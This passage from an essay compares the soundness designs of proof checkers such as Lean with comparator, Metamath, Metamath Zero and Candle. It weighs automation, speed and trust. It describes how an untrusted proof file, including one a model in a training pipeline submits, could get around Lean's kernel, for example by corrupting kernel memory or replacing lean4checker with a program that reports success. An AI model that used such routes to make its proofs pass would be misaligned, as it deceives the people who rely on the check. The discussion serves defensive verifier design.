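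The first point is hard to dispute, but it does little to answer Adjedj, who wanted the kernel, not the elaborator, to check everything. The point about attackers does apply to Adjedj's rule, since someone who writes the compiled file by hand can bypass a closed interface. The everyday kernel does not run in its own process, so de Moura's reply, like Carneiro's, assumes a separate check.

Both sides therefore accept that the shared process is unsafe, that the unchecked interfaces exist, and that ordinary proofs don't need them. They disagree about whether closing the interfaces is worthwhile when a determined attacker has other routes. The best argument for closing them is probably that it would catch honest errors. In Eric Wieser's example of a faulty derive handler, nobody is trying to get around the kernel, so a rule that sent every addition through the kernel would catch the mistake immediately.

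### A generator that can submit only source text

De Moura's attacker can write compiled files and modify memory. A model in a training pipeline may be unable to do either, because it returns a text file and the pipeline does everything else. This difference seems to weaken his reply.

But if the file may contain metaprograms, the model regains most of this access when Lean processes the file. Lean code can write `.olean` files wherever the build has write permission, and even a strict sandbox has to let a build write its own output. Hanson's unsafe cast put malformed data in the kernel's memory from an ordinary source file. Anne Baanen pointed out that a file could also replace lean4checker with a program that prints "Looks good to me". Morrison found this a little silly, since a C program could equally replace the C compiler, and Wieser noted that a read-only file system prevents the replacement.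 *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the same danger for the whole Lean installation, because a program can usually get the Lean binary's location from Lean.

The file can also replace the parser that reads the rest of its commands. Verso, Lean's documentation system, legitimately relies on this feature to switch to its own syntax.

So de Moura's reply holds for a text-only generator whose code runs, but only in part if a filter confines the file to the checked fragment before Lean processes anything. Such a file can't run its own code, which removes real opportunities to get around the kernel. That is a good reason for a benchmark to adopt the restriction. The kernel still has to be correct, because the filter might let something through. Anyone who left a kernel bug unfixed because the filter hid it would be making the mistake de Moura describes.

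Thomas, the metaprogrammer who co-wrote the essay, gives a reason not to extend such a ban to everyone. He uses metaprograms to inspect suspicious proofs, and thinks a fake that gets past the kernel will rarely look normal under every test that he and others can devise. But inspectors need metaprogramming only in their own files. Thomas would export the proof as text, which contains no executable code, and examine it in a fresh Lean process. This works just as well if the proof's author had no access to metaprogramming.

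Kyle Miller suggested a mode that restricts a module to the "math part" of Lean, which would give both sides most of what they want. Users would keep full control of their own files and could require the restricted mode for files from strangers.

### Proofs that contain no code

Some systems, such as Metamath, have never let a proof run code. Norman Megill developed Metamath in 1990, and its largest library, set.mm, builds mathematics from the standard axioms of set theory. A Metamath proof is a list of references to axioms and earlier theorems. The checker substitutes expressions for the variables in each one and confirms that the results fit together.

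Suppose the goal is to prove "b implies a" from the hypothesis `h` that a holds. A standard axiom, `a1`, states that a implies (b implies a). *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) writes the proof as `mp a1 h`, which applies modus ponens to `a1` and `h`. A proof can contain only steps like this, so it cannot open a file, redefine a command or edit a table.

Metamath's checking procedure is so simple that by 2019 people had written 17 verifiers for it, in almost as many languages. But a proof file without code can still be unsafe. Metamath treats a definition as an axiom that relates a new symbol to its meaning, and its official rules don't include a check that the axiom is a genuine definition. Only one of the 17 verifiers offered such a check. A recipient who doesn't trust the author therefore has to forbid all new axioms, including definitions, which few long proofs can do without.

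Carneiro designed Metamath Zero partly to fix this. One person writes a specification file with the axioms and the theorems to prove, and the proof author supplies a separate binary file, which may add definitions and lemmas but no axioms. His example is a competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem that accepts entries from people acting in bad faith and "gigabytes-long machine learned proofs". The specification has to define natural numbers and powers but none of the advanced theory used in the proof. In set.mm, leaving out the theorems and their proofs would remove over 99 percent of the formal content.

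The verifier runs in its own process, because in a language like C++ a memory error anywhere in a program can corrupt a kernel that shares its memory. Users therefore also have to trust the operating system to keep processes separate. By 2019, Carneiro had stated a theorem that the verifier's machine code is correct, but he had not yet proved it.

Metamath Zero does have metaprogramming in its tool for writing proofs, which includes a full programming language based on Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Carneiro used this language to generate routine lemmas for each new definition. The code runs before the author sends the proof, and the recipient gets only the result. For a test library of about 1,000 theorems, running the authoring tool took 306 milliseconds and checking its output took 2 milliseconds.

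*Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes how Carnap, software for teaching logic, is adopting this arrangement, with an untrusted proof compiler and a separate Metamath Zero verifier. Carnap's developers care more about having a verifier "small enough to fit in one person's head" than about speed. Because the verifier reads each logic's axioms as data, they can add a new logic without changing any trusted code.

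Lean's export format offers something similar. `comparator` builds the author's source, so it has to run the author's code in a sandbox. In principle, an author could send only the exported text, and the recipient would not have to run any of the author's code. But an exported proof is far larger than its source, and the recipient would have no readable proof to learn from or maintain.

### What each design costs

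| Design | Automation | Speed | What a recipient trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | Only in outside tools; the proof has to list every step | About 8 seconds for set.mm with the reference verifier in 2019 | The verifier, the axioms and the definitions |
| Metamath Zero | Any code on the author's side, none in the proof | About 0.2 seconds for a translation of set.mm | The verifier, the specification and the separation of processes |
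| Candle | Code in proof files, without unsafe features | The safety proof adds no checks while the program runs | HOL4, the formal model of the processor and the computer itself |
| Lean with `comparator` | Any code | An extra build, export and check, such as 20 seconds for one Erdős problem | The challenge file, the sandbox and at least one kernel |

All four also require the reader to understand the statement.

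Carneiro compares the 195 milliseconds Metamath Zero took to check more than 34,000 proofs with the hour or more that Isabelle, Coq or Lean needed to compile a library, but calls the comparison unfair. Compiling a library includes running all its tactics, and he had rearranged set.mm for fast checking. A fairer comparison leaves out the tactics. The fastest checker in Lean Kernel Arena takes 63 seconds to check Mathlib's 283,000 or so theorems, or 0.22 milliseconds each, against about 0.006 milliseconds for Metamath Zero. This makes Metamath Zero roughly 40 times faster per theorem, though the hardware and theorems differ, whereas Carneiro's figures suggest a factor of 10,000 or more.

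Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, is the only one of the four in which a file's code can run beside the kernel without endangering it, so it comes closest to what Petur Vetle wanted from Lean, everyday checking that users can rely on. But its users lose language features that ordinary ML programs use. In 2019, according to Carneiro, Candle could not handle many of the techniques used in the correctness proof of its own compiler, and rerunning that proof, which only a sceptic would need to do, took around 14 hours.

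Lean's users keep all their automation but have to set up a second check. The first version of that check added about six minutes to each automated test of Mathlib in 2023. A second check also can't catch an invalid proof if the kernel performing it has a fault that lets the proof through, as happened when the Collatz file passed `comparator`.

Weaker automation may be less of a drawback than it used to be, because tactics mainly save human effort. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines after 11 days. Hales also cites a project by J. Urban that produced 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, in a proof assistant based on set theory rather than Lean's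 type theory. If models can easily write long, explicit proofs, a format without code is more practical for them than it was for people. Urban's project is only suggestive, though, since that assistant may have had its own automation.
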